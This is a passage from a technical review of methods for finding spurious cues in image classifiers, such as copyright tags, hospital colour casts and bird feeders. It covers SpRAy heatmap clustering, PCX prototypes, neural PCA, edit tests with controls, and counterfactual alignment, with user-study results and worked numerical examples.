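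Searching for concepts automatically doesn't help much either. One such tool, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as candidate concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the cutting step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Sourget and colleagues warn that explanations of single images may also miss the noise pattern of a particular scanner, which is spread over the whole X-ray.

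### What 200 people did with the explanations

Measures such as SSIM don't show whether a person would notice a problem, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They asked 200 people to rate dog breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy), and warned one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before, while 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The table gives the median ratings.

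| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the 2, which came from people who had concept scores and had received the warning, amounts to a rejection. Concept scores have an advantage here because they can attach a name and a number to the suspected cue, but someone must first think of the cue. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of a hand, the scores didn't separate the spurious network from the normal one.

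People who received no warning rated the spurious network 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without an explanation. The explanations therefore made them a little more cautious, but the paper's summary omits this and says that none of the methods was effective. With heatmaps or concept scores, they also rated the normal network higher than the spurious one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company might well use a network with that rating.

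The influential training images got a 3 in every column, so they didn't help people distinguish the networks. For a tagged image, the spurious network's most influential training images were more likely to have the tag, but also more likely to belong to the correct class. Someone who doesn't know about the tag sees mostly images of the correct class and may even be reassured that the network works well.

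### Clinicians and biased heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one, and half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

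| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps seemed to reduce the harm by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even a reduction of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians worse off than with no AI.

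People can follow a biased model's prediction even when its heatmap is obviously misplaced. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. In one example, its heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

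Heatmaps can be more useful when the classifier is good. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of the gain may have come from having already seen the images once. The network's highlights usually fell on the tumour, so the study tested whether a good map helps people find a tumour rather than whether a map exposes a flawed network.

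A clear explanation may not be enough to reveal an unknown correlation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people used explanations to learn to predict a classifier's decisions on new images. One task used a classifier with a bias on pictures of huskies. People predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. Asking people to predict new decisions is a better test than asking whether they like an explanation, because their predictions can be checked against what the classifier decided.

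In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students said whether each map sufficiently explained the decision and whether they trusted the label. If a network relies on a hidden cue, a map that gets a high trust rating has misled the reader.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), which didn't focus on images, explanations that stated the size and direction of each feature's influence improved people's understanding by 0.68 standard deviations but increased their perception of bias by only 0.22. People can understand what a model uses without recognising that it shouldn't use it. Persuasive additions to an explanation can make people less critical of a model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations with three levels of such additions, for a model that predicts who will pass the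 bar exam, and, as its title states, the additions led to unjustified support.

### Information that a program can find

Explanations may contain traces of a cue even when people fail to find it. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without it, on simple pictures of shapes. They then used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train another classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from. Its accuracy on the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unlike SSIM, the score has the same meaning for heatmaps, concepts and influential training images.

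With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, the program was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class that had never had it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use.

This counters the claim that explanations are ineffective, but it doesn't yet help the engineer with the knee classifier. Training such a detector requires dozens of networks that rely on the cue and dozens that don't, so whoever trains it must already know the cue. The researchers trained and tested each detector on the same kind of cue. It would be more useful to train a detector on tags and stripes and then test it on blur. The detector may also respond to side effects of training the networks on altered images that have little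 to do with how a network reached a particular decision.

Newer tools try to suggest the cue itself. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent that lists possible biases, runs experiments on the classifier and revises the list until the results support one of them, for example that a dog classifier prefers white dogs. The cue still has to be guessed, but the agent does this instead of the engineer.

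*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) starts from the features inside a vision transformer instead. Its method flags a feature if the network relies on it heavily for a class but the feature rarely occurs with that class in a reference set of images. The paper reports examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a network trained on ImageNet. The result depends on the reference images. If they come from the same collection as the training data and have the same tags, those tags will often occur with the class, and the method may not flag them.

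## Comparing decisions across a dataset to find unusual ones

An engineer can find unusual decisions by sorting a classifier's heatmaps by similarity. Suppose the classifier gives 500 horse pictures the same label, and 100 of their heatmaps have the same bright corner. One such heatmap could easily be dismissed as noise, but a group that large suggests that the classifier reached the label differently for those pictures. The engineer doesn't need to suspect a cue beforehand and can look for one by checking what the pictures in each group have in common.

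### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues used this idea to group the horse heatmaps from PASCAL VOC. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, handles one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the next steps and makes the grouping more robust.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each heatmap has links to the heatmaps most like it.
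4. Split the graph into groups with spectral clustering.
5. Have a person look at the images and heatmaps in each group.

A common choice for the strength of the link between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The setting $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. If neither heatmap is among the other's nearest neighbours, the link is 0. Spectral clustering puts these values in a matrix $S$ and computes

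$$L = I - D^{-1}S,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ holds each heatmap's total link strength. The eigenvectors of $L$ are the lists of numbers that $L$ only rescales, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. Small eigenvalues belong to eigenvectors that give strongly linked heatmaps similar numbers.

Suppose two horse heatmaps highlight the animal and two highlight the corner. The links are 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, ignoring each heatmap's link to itself. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.36, 1.82 and 1.82. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.36 is positive for one pair and negative for the other. If all the links were 0.5, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, which indicates a single group.

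For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. They highlighted the copyright tag in both remaining groups, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures, so a single cue can produce several groups.

The tag was already known, but SpRAy also found a flaw in the neural network used as the control in the horse comparison. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders of other pictures. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heatmaps highlighted it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem, which is good evidence that grouping heatmaps can reveal what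 a person misses when looking at them one by one.

### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

Inspecting eigenvalues by hand is feasible for 20 classes but impractical for ImageNet's 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) added a score for ranking classes by how clearly their heatmaps fall into separate groups. The score is based on the ratio of the spread between groups to the spread within them. For example, in one dimension, two equally large groups with averages of 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 within each group have a ratio of 4. If the averages were 0 and 1, the ratio would be 0.25. For each class, the software calculates this ratio for several numbers of groups and averages the results.

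They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured a fifth of its training pictures and trained a separate network. The score was high for six of the networks. Five of these had clearly learned the colour, because their accuracy fell below 30% when every test picture had it. The sixth, for the digit 1, was much less affected. The network for the digit 8 often wrongly classified coloured digits as an 8, but its score was close to zero, so SpRAy missed a cue that the network used.

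On ImageNet, they applied the method to VGG-16 and examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones by hand. A high score was a strong sign of an artefact. But they also found occasional artefacts among the lowest 20, so a low score doesn't clear a class. They judged by eye what counted as an artefact, and another team might have drawn the line elsewhere. These are some of the groups they found:

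| Class | What the pictures in the group share |
|---|---|
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle, or a watermark in the bottom right corner |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Stole | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Laptop | The same computer-generated laptop, with different patterns on the lid |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The same pattern of cut lines |
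| Swimming trunks | A man's upper body |

The last group shows why a person still has to judge the results. Of 32 groups of swimming trunks pictures, the torsos stood out third most, behind two groups that contained good examples of swimming trunks. The torsos were clearest when the researchers grouped relevance scores from the network's fourth layer, whereas the laptops and the grey border stood out most in ordinary pixel heatmaps. An engineer who tries only pixel heatmaps may therefore miss a more complex cue.

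An engineer who finds a group still doesn't know how much the cue matters. When Anders and colleagues added the garbage truck watermark to every test picture, accuracy hardly changed, but when they added the jigsaw pattern, it collapsed.

### Ten images against the trend

SpRAy worked well for finding a tag that appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures. Delzer and Bender tested it on a harder task. They trained ResNet-18 networks on datasets in which very few images went against the spurious correlation, then used SpRAy to label each image by whether it contained the cue. Several methods for repairing a classifier need such labels.

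Most of the datasets had 1,000 images, 500 for each of two classes. In the symmetric version, the cue appeared in 2% of one class and 98% of the other, so each class had ten images that went against the trend. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other, so only the second class had such a group of ten. The Follicles dataset, which contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions.

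The table gives the share of images in each SpRAy group that belonged there. Where a dataset has several small or large groups, the table lists each one.

| Dataset | Cue | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 100%, 82% | 100%, 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 100% | 99%, 98%, 99.8% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 20%, 58% | 99%, 99% |
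| Smiling faces, asymmetric | Opacity of a watermark | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Breast cancer tissue, symmetric | Colour cast of the hospital | 73% in one class, none usable in the other | 99.6% in one class, none usable in the other |
| Breast cancer tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast of the hospital | 82% | 71%, 65%, 99.8% |
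| Follicles | Size of the follicle | 76%, 63% | 87%, 97% |

The high figures for the large groups mean little in the symmetric datasets, because putting every image of a class in the large group would be right 98% of the time. The results for the small groups are more informative. For the faces with the watermark, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

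Chance patterns caused some of the failures. A few tissue images contained a black bar, and all of them happened to show healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the hospital's colour cast. On the hair pictures, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for a different cue, but an engineer with no particular cue in mind might find it useful to know about the black bar. Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the networks relied on these patterns.

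SpRAy also needed much more manual work than one would expect from the five steps. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, possibly because the groups differed greatly in size. The researchers instead plotted the images on two-dimensional maps, with similar explanations close together, and outlined the groups by hand. The choice of network layer affected the results most. A middle layer worked best for background brightness, while one of the last layers usually worked best for the other cues. Clearer heatmaps didn't reliably produce better groups, since some of the clear ones for faces produced bad groups and less clear ones for squares produced good groups.

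Delzer and Bender knew which cue they wanted to find, so they could keep changing the settings until it appeared. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their results. But their test was stricter than an audit needs to be, because they had to label every image correctly. An auditor only has to notice what a few pictures in a group have in common to discover the copyright tag.

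### Prototypes of ordinary decisions

SpRAy describes a collection of decisions, but a hospital also needs to know whether the decision on the next scan is unusual. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) for this purpose. PCX learns what ordinary decisions for each class look like and compares every new decision with them.

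It represents a decision by a list of concept relevances, $\nu$, instead of a heatmap. To compute them, the software runs LRP from the output back to one of the network's later layers and adds up each neuron's relevance there. Each neuron counts as one concept. A person can identify the concept by looking at the image regions for which the neuron was most relevant, which might all show feathers, or all show water.

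PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists from all the training images of class $k$:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each term is a Gaussian that models a cluster of similar decisions. Its centre $\mu_i^k$ is a prototype, $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how the decisions vary around it, and $\lambda_i^k$ is the cluster's share of the class. A class can have several prototypes, for example one for flamingos seen up close and another for flamingos standing in water. For a new decision, PCX computes the log-likelihood $\log p^k(\nu)$, which is low if the decision is unusual for the class. The difference from the nearest prototype, $\nu - \mu_i^k$, shows which concepts the network used more or less than normal.

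In an invented example, the class "flamingo" has one prototype with relevances of 0.6 for feathers, 0.3 for red and 0.1 for water. Each has a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. The network labels two new pictures "flamingo":

| | Feather | Red | Water | Mahalanobis distance | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Picture A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
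| Picture B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7.5 | −23.8 |

Picture B differs from the prototype by −0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, which is −4, −2 and 6 standard deviations. The squares of these last three numbers add up to 56, and the square root of 56 is about 7.5. The decision relied far too much on water and too little on feathers and red, so someone should check whether the picture contains a flamingo. Picture A differs by only half a standard deviation in two concepts, so the decision about it is ordinary.

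The number of prototypes affects this result. Suppose the training data contain many flamingos in lakes, and the mixture has a second prototype at 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. Picture B is then only 0.7 away from the nearest prototype and looks ordinary, although the network depends on water as much as before.

PCX uses relevances because a neuron can be active without affecting the label. Dreyer and colleagues compared relevances with activations by using each to sort ImageNet pictures into eight related animal classes, where guessing would be 12.5% accurate. Accuracy was between 56% and 71% with relevances, depending on the network, and between 28% and 40% with each neuron's highest activation.

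An experiment by Anders and colleagues also suggests that activations are poorly suited to finding spurious cues. They added a tiny grey patch to a quarter of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10. Searching for images with unusual activations within the class did no better than chance at finding the pictures with the patch. When they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and changed their labels to "airplane", the same method found them perfectly. A frog labelled "airplane" would stand out in the class even without the patch, whereas an airplane picture with the patch is still mostly like the others.

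### What PCX found in ImageNet

The prototypes revealed labelling errors as well as spurious cues. In ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car", a class meant for railway carriages. They also found lynxes behind fences and dogs with tennis balls, in groups large enough to have their own prototypes.

In the class "carton", one group of training decisions lay far from the prototype. Its pictures showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network had learned to treat features of cats as evidence for a carton. The prototype was also flawed, because its most characteristic concept was the watermark with Chinese characters. A search for unusual decisions would have found the cats but not the watermark, which was part of an ordinary carton decision. Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes before using them as a standard for new decisions.

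Dreyer and colleagues also used the likelihood as an out-of-distribution score. For three networks trained on bird species, they measured how well it separated birds from unrelated pictures such as rooms, landscapes and textures. PCX had an average AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for the highest softmax probability and 87.4% for the energy score. Much of the gap between PCX and the energy score comes from EfficientNet, where the energy score averaged only 71%. On the other two networks it averaged 96%, against 98% or 99% for PCX. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the energy score was slightly better than PCX on average. The comparison left out the harder case of bird habitats without birds.

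PCX can explain its own mistakes. One blurry picture of a scene was labeled "Windsor tie", and PCX classed it as ordinary because blur was a highly relevant concept for both the picture and the tie prototype. Many of the training pictures of ties are low-resolution, and the network had learned to associate blur with the class. Concepts that can represent blur are useful because ordinary heatmaps failed to show reliance on it in the experiments with X-rays and dogs.

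PCX is harder to use with little data. Fitting a mixture requires estimating how every pair of concepts varies together, and a layer of 512 neurons has more than 130,000 such pairs. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when a class has few images. They also leave open how to choose the number of prototypes and how to define concepts that people can easily understand.

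### Neural PCA and photographs of the cue alone

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that trigger a label by themselves. Their method works with the 2,048 features just before the final layer of a ResNet-50. Multiplying each feature by its weight for class $k$ gives a list of contributions, which add up to the class's logit apart from a constant. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these lists vary most among the training images of the class. The logit becomes a sum of one contribution per direction:

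$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the bird in a hummingbird picture contributes 3, and a feeder, if present, adds 2. If 15% of the pictures have a feeder, the average contributions are 3 and 0.3. Only the feeder varies between pictures, so PCA finds the feeder direction. After subtracting the average, the feeder's contribution is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 in pictures with a feeder and −0.3 in those without. In the real training data, about 15% of the hummingbird pictures show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

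For each direction, the software also changes a plain grey image step by step to maximise the direction's contribution. If the result shows a feeder without a bird and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder probably triggers the label by itself. This method requires an adversarially robust network, one trained to keep its label when someone makes small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. With an ordinary network, the result would look like meaningless noise.

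A person then looked at ten directions per class, each with its generated image, five training pictures and Grad-CAM maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious cues in 233 classes remained. They include graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus plants for koalas and water jets for fireboats. An earlier search, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, found 630 cues with looser criteria but missed the hummingbird feeder.

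To check the cues on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million pictures for ones that show the cue but not the object. Some of the feeder pictures had bees on the feeder, and several networks labelled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues and published them as a test set called Spurious ImageNet.

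They scored each classifier by how well its predicted probability separates real pictures of a class from pictures of the cue alone.

| Classifier | Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for the search | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
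| BEiT-L, a larger vision transformer | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.921 |
| CLIP ViT-L | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 0.912 |

A score of 0.630 means that in 37% of comparisons, a picture with only the cue got a higher probability than a real picture of the class. For BEiT-L, the figure was 8%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes, probably helped because some of the cues are classes there, including flags and bird feeders. A network has to learn that a feeder is not a hummingbird if both are possible labels. But the classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected, and pretraining on LAION-2B, a far larger collection of captioned pictures, did no better on average than pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

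These scores don't measure how often a classifier fails in normal use. The researchers only accepted a photograph if at least two of four chosen networks gave it the wrong label, and the robust ResNet-50 was one of the four. This selection makes the test harder, especially for those networks and similar ones. The results are still good evidence that the cues come mainly from the training data, since a search with one network found photographs that very different networks also misclassified.

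### Letting a program name the cue

All of these methods require a person to look at a group of pictures and name their common feature. Newer tools automate some of this work. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses models that describe images in words and collects the things they mention. On Waterbirds, it often returned "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" without any labels for the birds or backgrounds. These words name the cue correctly, but every Waterbirds picture has a background of water or land, so an engineer can't conclude from their frequency alone that a particular classifier relies on the background.

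Other tools label parts of the classifier. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) map each neuron into the shared image and text space of a model such as CLIP. An engineer can then search for neurons related to an unwanted concept and for the training images responsible for them. CLIP's sensitivity to text in pictures may affect these labels too.

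A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so any name for it is misleading. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of a vision transformer into more specific features. An engineer can select a patch of an image, see other images with the same feature, and then change the feature to test its effect on the output.

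A plausible name can still be wrong, so the better tools test it. After reaching a conclusion, the AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* runs the classifier on new images with and without the suspected attribute and scores how well its explanation fits the results. *SpurLens* (2025), made for language models that accept images, uses an object detector to find pictures containing objects from a suggested list. It then compares how well the model recognises the target with and without each object. If recognition is much better when the object is present, that object is probably a spurious cue. Because it relies on an object detector, the tool can't find cues such as blur or a colour cast.

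*CB-SLICE* (2026) looks for groups of errors instead of groups of explanations. It works with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose the label. These names are already available to describe each group, whereas earlier tools typically needed a language model to do so. But a search for errors can only find a cue that has caused errors in the validation data, and a cue like the copyright tag may cause none there.

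The clearest figures on how often automatic naming succeeds come from sound recordings. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), the researchers planted five spurious sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned to rely on four. Their tool groups recurring patterns in the explanations and has a language model name them. It named three of the four cues clearly but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that hadn't learned a cue. The results are encouraging, but four cues are too few to estimate a success rate, and the rate for images may be higher or lower.

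### Cues that look ordinary and cues that are missing

Comparing decisions within a class can only reveal differences within that class. If nearly all horse pictures had a copyright tag, their heatmaps would form the main group, and the few pictures without a tag would look unusual. An engineer who treats the main group as the standard might discard the only decisions that depended on the horse. In each class of Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, 490 pictures similarly followed the trend and ten went against it.

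The same problem affects PCX and neural PCA. PCX fits its prototypes to whatever the network usually does, as the carton watermark shows. In the invented hummingbird example, if every picture had a feeder, the feeder would always contribute exactly 2. That contribution would become part of the constant, so PCA would find no direction for the feeder, even though the network would depend on it more than before.

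Comparing prototypes between classes can help reveal such cues. A watermark that is highly relevant for cartons but not for other kinds of packaging is suspicious even if it is normal for cartons. Auditing the classifier on pictures from a source where the cue is less common also helps. If only half of the new horse pictures have a tag, a classifier that relies on the tag should produce two groups of heatmaps instead of the one it produced on the training data.

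SpRAy can't find a cue that is missing from the audited images, and neither can a person looking at single heatmaps. SpRAy is also likely to miss a tag that appears on only one X-ray among thousands, because one heatmap doesn't form a group and the software may assign it to the nearest group. PCX could flag that X-ray as unusual when it arrives, but only if the tag changes the concept relevances by more than they normally vary.

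## Confirming a suspected cue and tracing it to training images

A hundred horse heatmaps with the same bright corner are a good reason to suspect the copyright tag, but they don't prove that the classifier depends on it. A heatmap can highlight a mark that has little effect on the label, as with the garbage truck watermark, and it can also miss a cue that the classifier uses. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) gives an example of a missed cue in a photograph of a person with a tennis racket. The gradient map suggests that the network ignores the person, but removing the person makes the network stop detecting the racket. The network still detects a racket if the racket is removed and the person is left in.

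To find out whether the classifier depends on a cue, the engineer has to change only that cue in the image and see whether the decision changes.

### Two edits and a control

The test has four steps:

1. Remove the cue from pictures that have it, and count how many lose their label.
2. Add the cue to pictures of other things, and count how many gain the label.
3. Make a control edit of equal size on the same pictures, such as retouching a patch of sky or pasting in a different mark.
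4. Report the difference between the two shares of flipped labels, with its margin of error.

Suppose an engineer has 200 pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Half show tagged horses and half show other animals without a tag. These are invented results:

| Pictures | Flips after editing the tag | Flips after the control edit | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tagged horses, tag removed | 40 | 4 | 36 points | 26 to 46 |
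| 100 other animals, tag added | 55 | 2 | 53 points | 43 to 63 |

Every picture gets both edits, so the margin depends on the pictures that flip after only one of them. If $b$ of $n$ pictures flip only after the edit to the tag and $c$ flip only after the control edit, the difference and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

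Among the horses, 3 pictures flip both times, so $b$ is 37 and $c$ is 1. The difference is 0.36 with a standard error of 0.05, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, in each direction. With 20 horses and the same proportions, it would extend about 22 points. The formula also assumes independent pictures, so it understates the uncertainty for a hundred photographs from one afternoon at a riding school.

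The first row estimates how many correct labels depend on the tag, and the second estimates how often the tag would cause a false label. The 55% in the second row, before subtracting the control, is the spurious score from the experiments with hospital tags.

Counting label flips can miss a strong cue when the other evidence is also strong. In the invented horse classifier, removing the tag from a horse with a shape value of 1.5 lowers the logit from 3.5 to 0.5. The label stays "horse", although the tag supplied most of the original logit, so the engineer should also record the change in the logit.

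### People and tennis rackets

Plumb and colleagues ran the removal half of this test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines around the objects. Their ResNet-18 detected 86.6% of the tennis rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without people. They then covered the people with grey boxes, without covering the racket, and the model's prediction changed 63% of the time.

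Grey boxes are unusual inputs, so they may have caused some of these changes. The accuracy gap on unedited photographs avoids this problem, but pictures of rackets without people may differ in other ways, such as the size of the racket. The two results support each other because the same flaw is unlikely to explain both.

The outlines let Plumb and colleagues automate the search. They tested about 2,700 pairs of objects that appear together in at least 25 training images. For 29 of these pairs, removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. The table shows five of the 29.

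| Object to detect | Object removed | Share of all pictures with the removed object | Share among pictures of the object to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% |
| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Frisbee | Dog | 4% | 24% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% |

The network used people to detect toothbrushes, even though people are no more common in toothbrush pictures than in other pictures, so a table of labels by context would not have revealed this cue. In the last pair, the correlation is negative, and the network had learned that a cat means there is no tie.

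The team also built training sets of 2,000 pictures for 13 pairs of objects, with correlations of varying strength. In five pairs, the network's accuracy on balanced test pictures hardly fell even when the correlation was almost perfect. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to rely on a cue.

### Which context is legitimate

The 63% shows that the network uses people to detect rackets, but not whether it should. In SPIRE, Plumb and colleagues' method, the user decides this by labeling each pattern as spurious or valid. In another of their experiments, a network distinguished runways from streets, and removing the airplanes from runway pictures changed the prediction 50.7% of the time. An airplane is good evidence of a runway at a busy airport, but not when the task is to find disused airfields in photographs. So the user has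 to judge whether the connection will hold where the classifier will be used.

Dammu and Shah (2023) try to reduce this manual work in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*. For each class, they train a small model to predict from the network's activations whether the network will misclassify a picture. They turn an explanation of this model into a heatmap of the class's dependable features and compare that heatmap with the Grad-CAM map. A large difference flags a possible spurious cue, such as the tennis court for "racquet" or the tracks for "train".

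The method flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the test pictures, many for the same few cues. People still have to confirm each one, and Dammu and Shah argue that all current methods for images must rely on human knowledge. If nearly every picture of a class contains the cue, the small model may also treat it as a reliable feature and miss the cue.

### Counterfactual images

A grey box can hide a person, but a generative model can make edits that a box can't, such as turning a pointed nose into a round one, and it doesn't need outlines. The result is a counterfactual image, a realistic version of the picture with changes that alter the classifier's output.

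Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, make counterfactuals with an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers $z_0$, and its decoder $D$ redraws the picture from the list. They change the list in the direction that lowers the output of the classifier $f_b$ fastest:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\, \frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

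They increase $\lambda$ in steps until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. Because the decoder produces only images like those it was trained on, the altered image should look like a different face rather than noise.

A person could compare the two pictures by eye, but Cohen and colleagues also run other classifiers on both. If the edit lowers the output for "smiling" and also the output for "arched eyebrows", the two classifiers probably share features. They measure this counterfactual alignment by the relative change of the second classifier, $f_1$:

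$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b}$$

Here $\Delta$ stands for a classifier's output on the edited picture minus its output on the redrawn original. If "smiling" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and "arched eyebrows" from 0.7 to 0.4, the relative change is 0.5. A value of 0 means the second classifier's output didn't change, and a negative value means it moved in the opposite direction.

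To test the measure, they planted a cue by adding 0.3 times the eyebrow classifier's output to the smile classifier's output. On one face, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This was an easy test, because the same eyebrow classifier supplied the cue and detected it. With a weight of 0.3, a relative change of 0.97 means that the eyebrows caused only 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the drop in the combined output. A high relative change therefore shows that two classifiers share features, but it doesn't measure how much of the decision depends on those features.

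On Waterbirds, the relative change between a waterbird classifier and a water classifier was 0.35 after ordinary training and 0.25 after training designed to reduce error on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. The second network also had a higher AUROC on birds against their less usual background, 0.92 compared with 0.69. A third network had a relative change of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.65. As expected, networks with a lower relative change had a higher AUROC, but only three networks were compared, and it isn't clear what relative change a classifier that ignores water would have.

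The second classifier can also give misleading results. In an example from the same paper, a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both give low outputs for beaches. An edit that adds a beach lowers both outputs, so cows and chickens appear related. A beach classifier that relies on the absence of cows won't change its output when an edit changes only the beach, so the engineer would miss the cow classifier's use of the background. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers for the same concept, each with different training data.

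### When the edit changes more than the cue

An edit test counts every flipped prediction as an effect of the suspected cue, even if something else in the edit caused it. A box covering a person also hides the background between the arms and legs. If the classifier uses the court rather than the player, the engineer will count the flips correctly but attribute them to the wrong cue. An object pasted into another photograph may have the wrong size, lighting or position, and the classifier may respond to that. The unnatural patches that distort explanations based on masking also inflate the flip rate.

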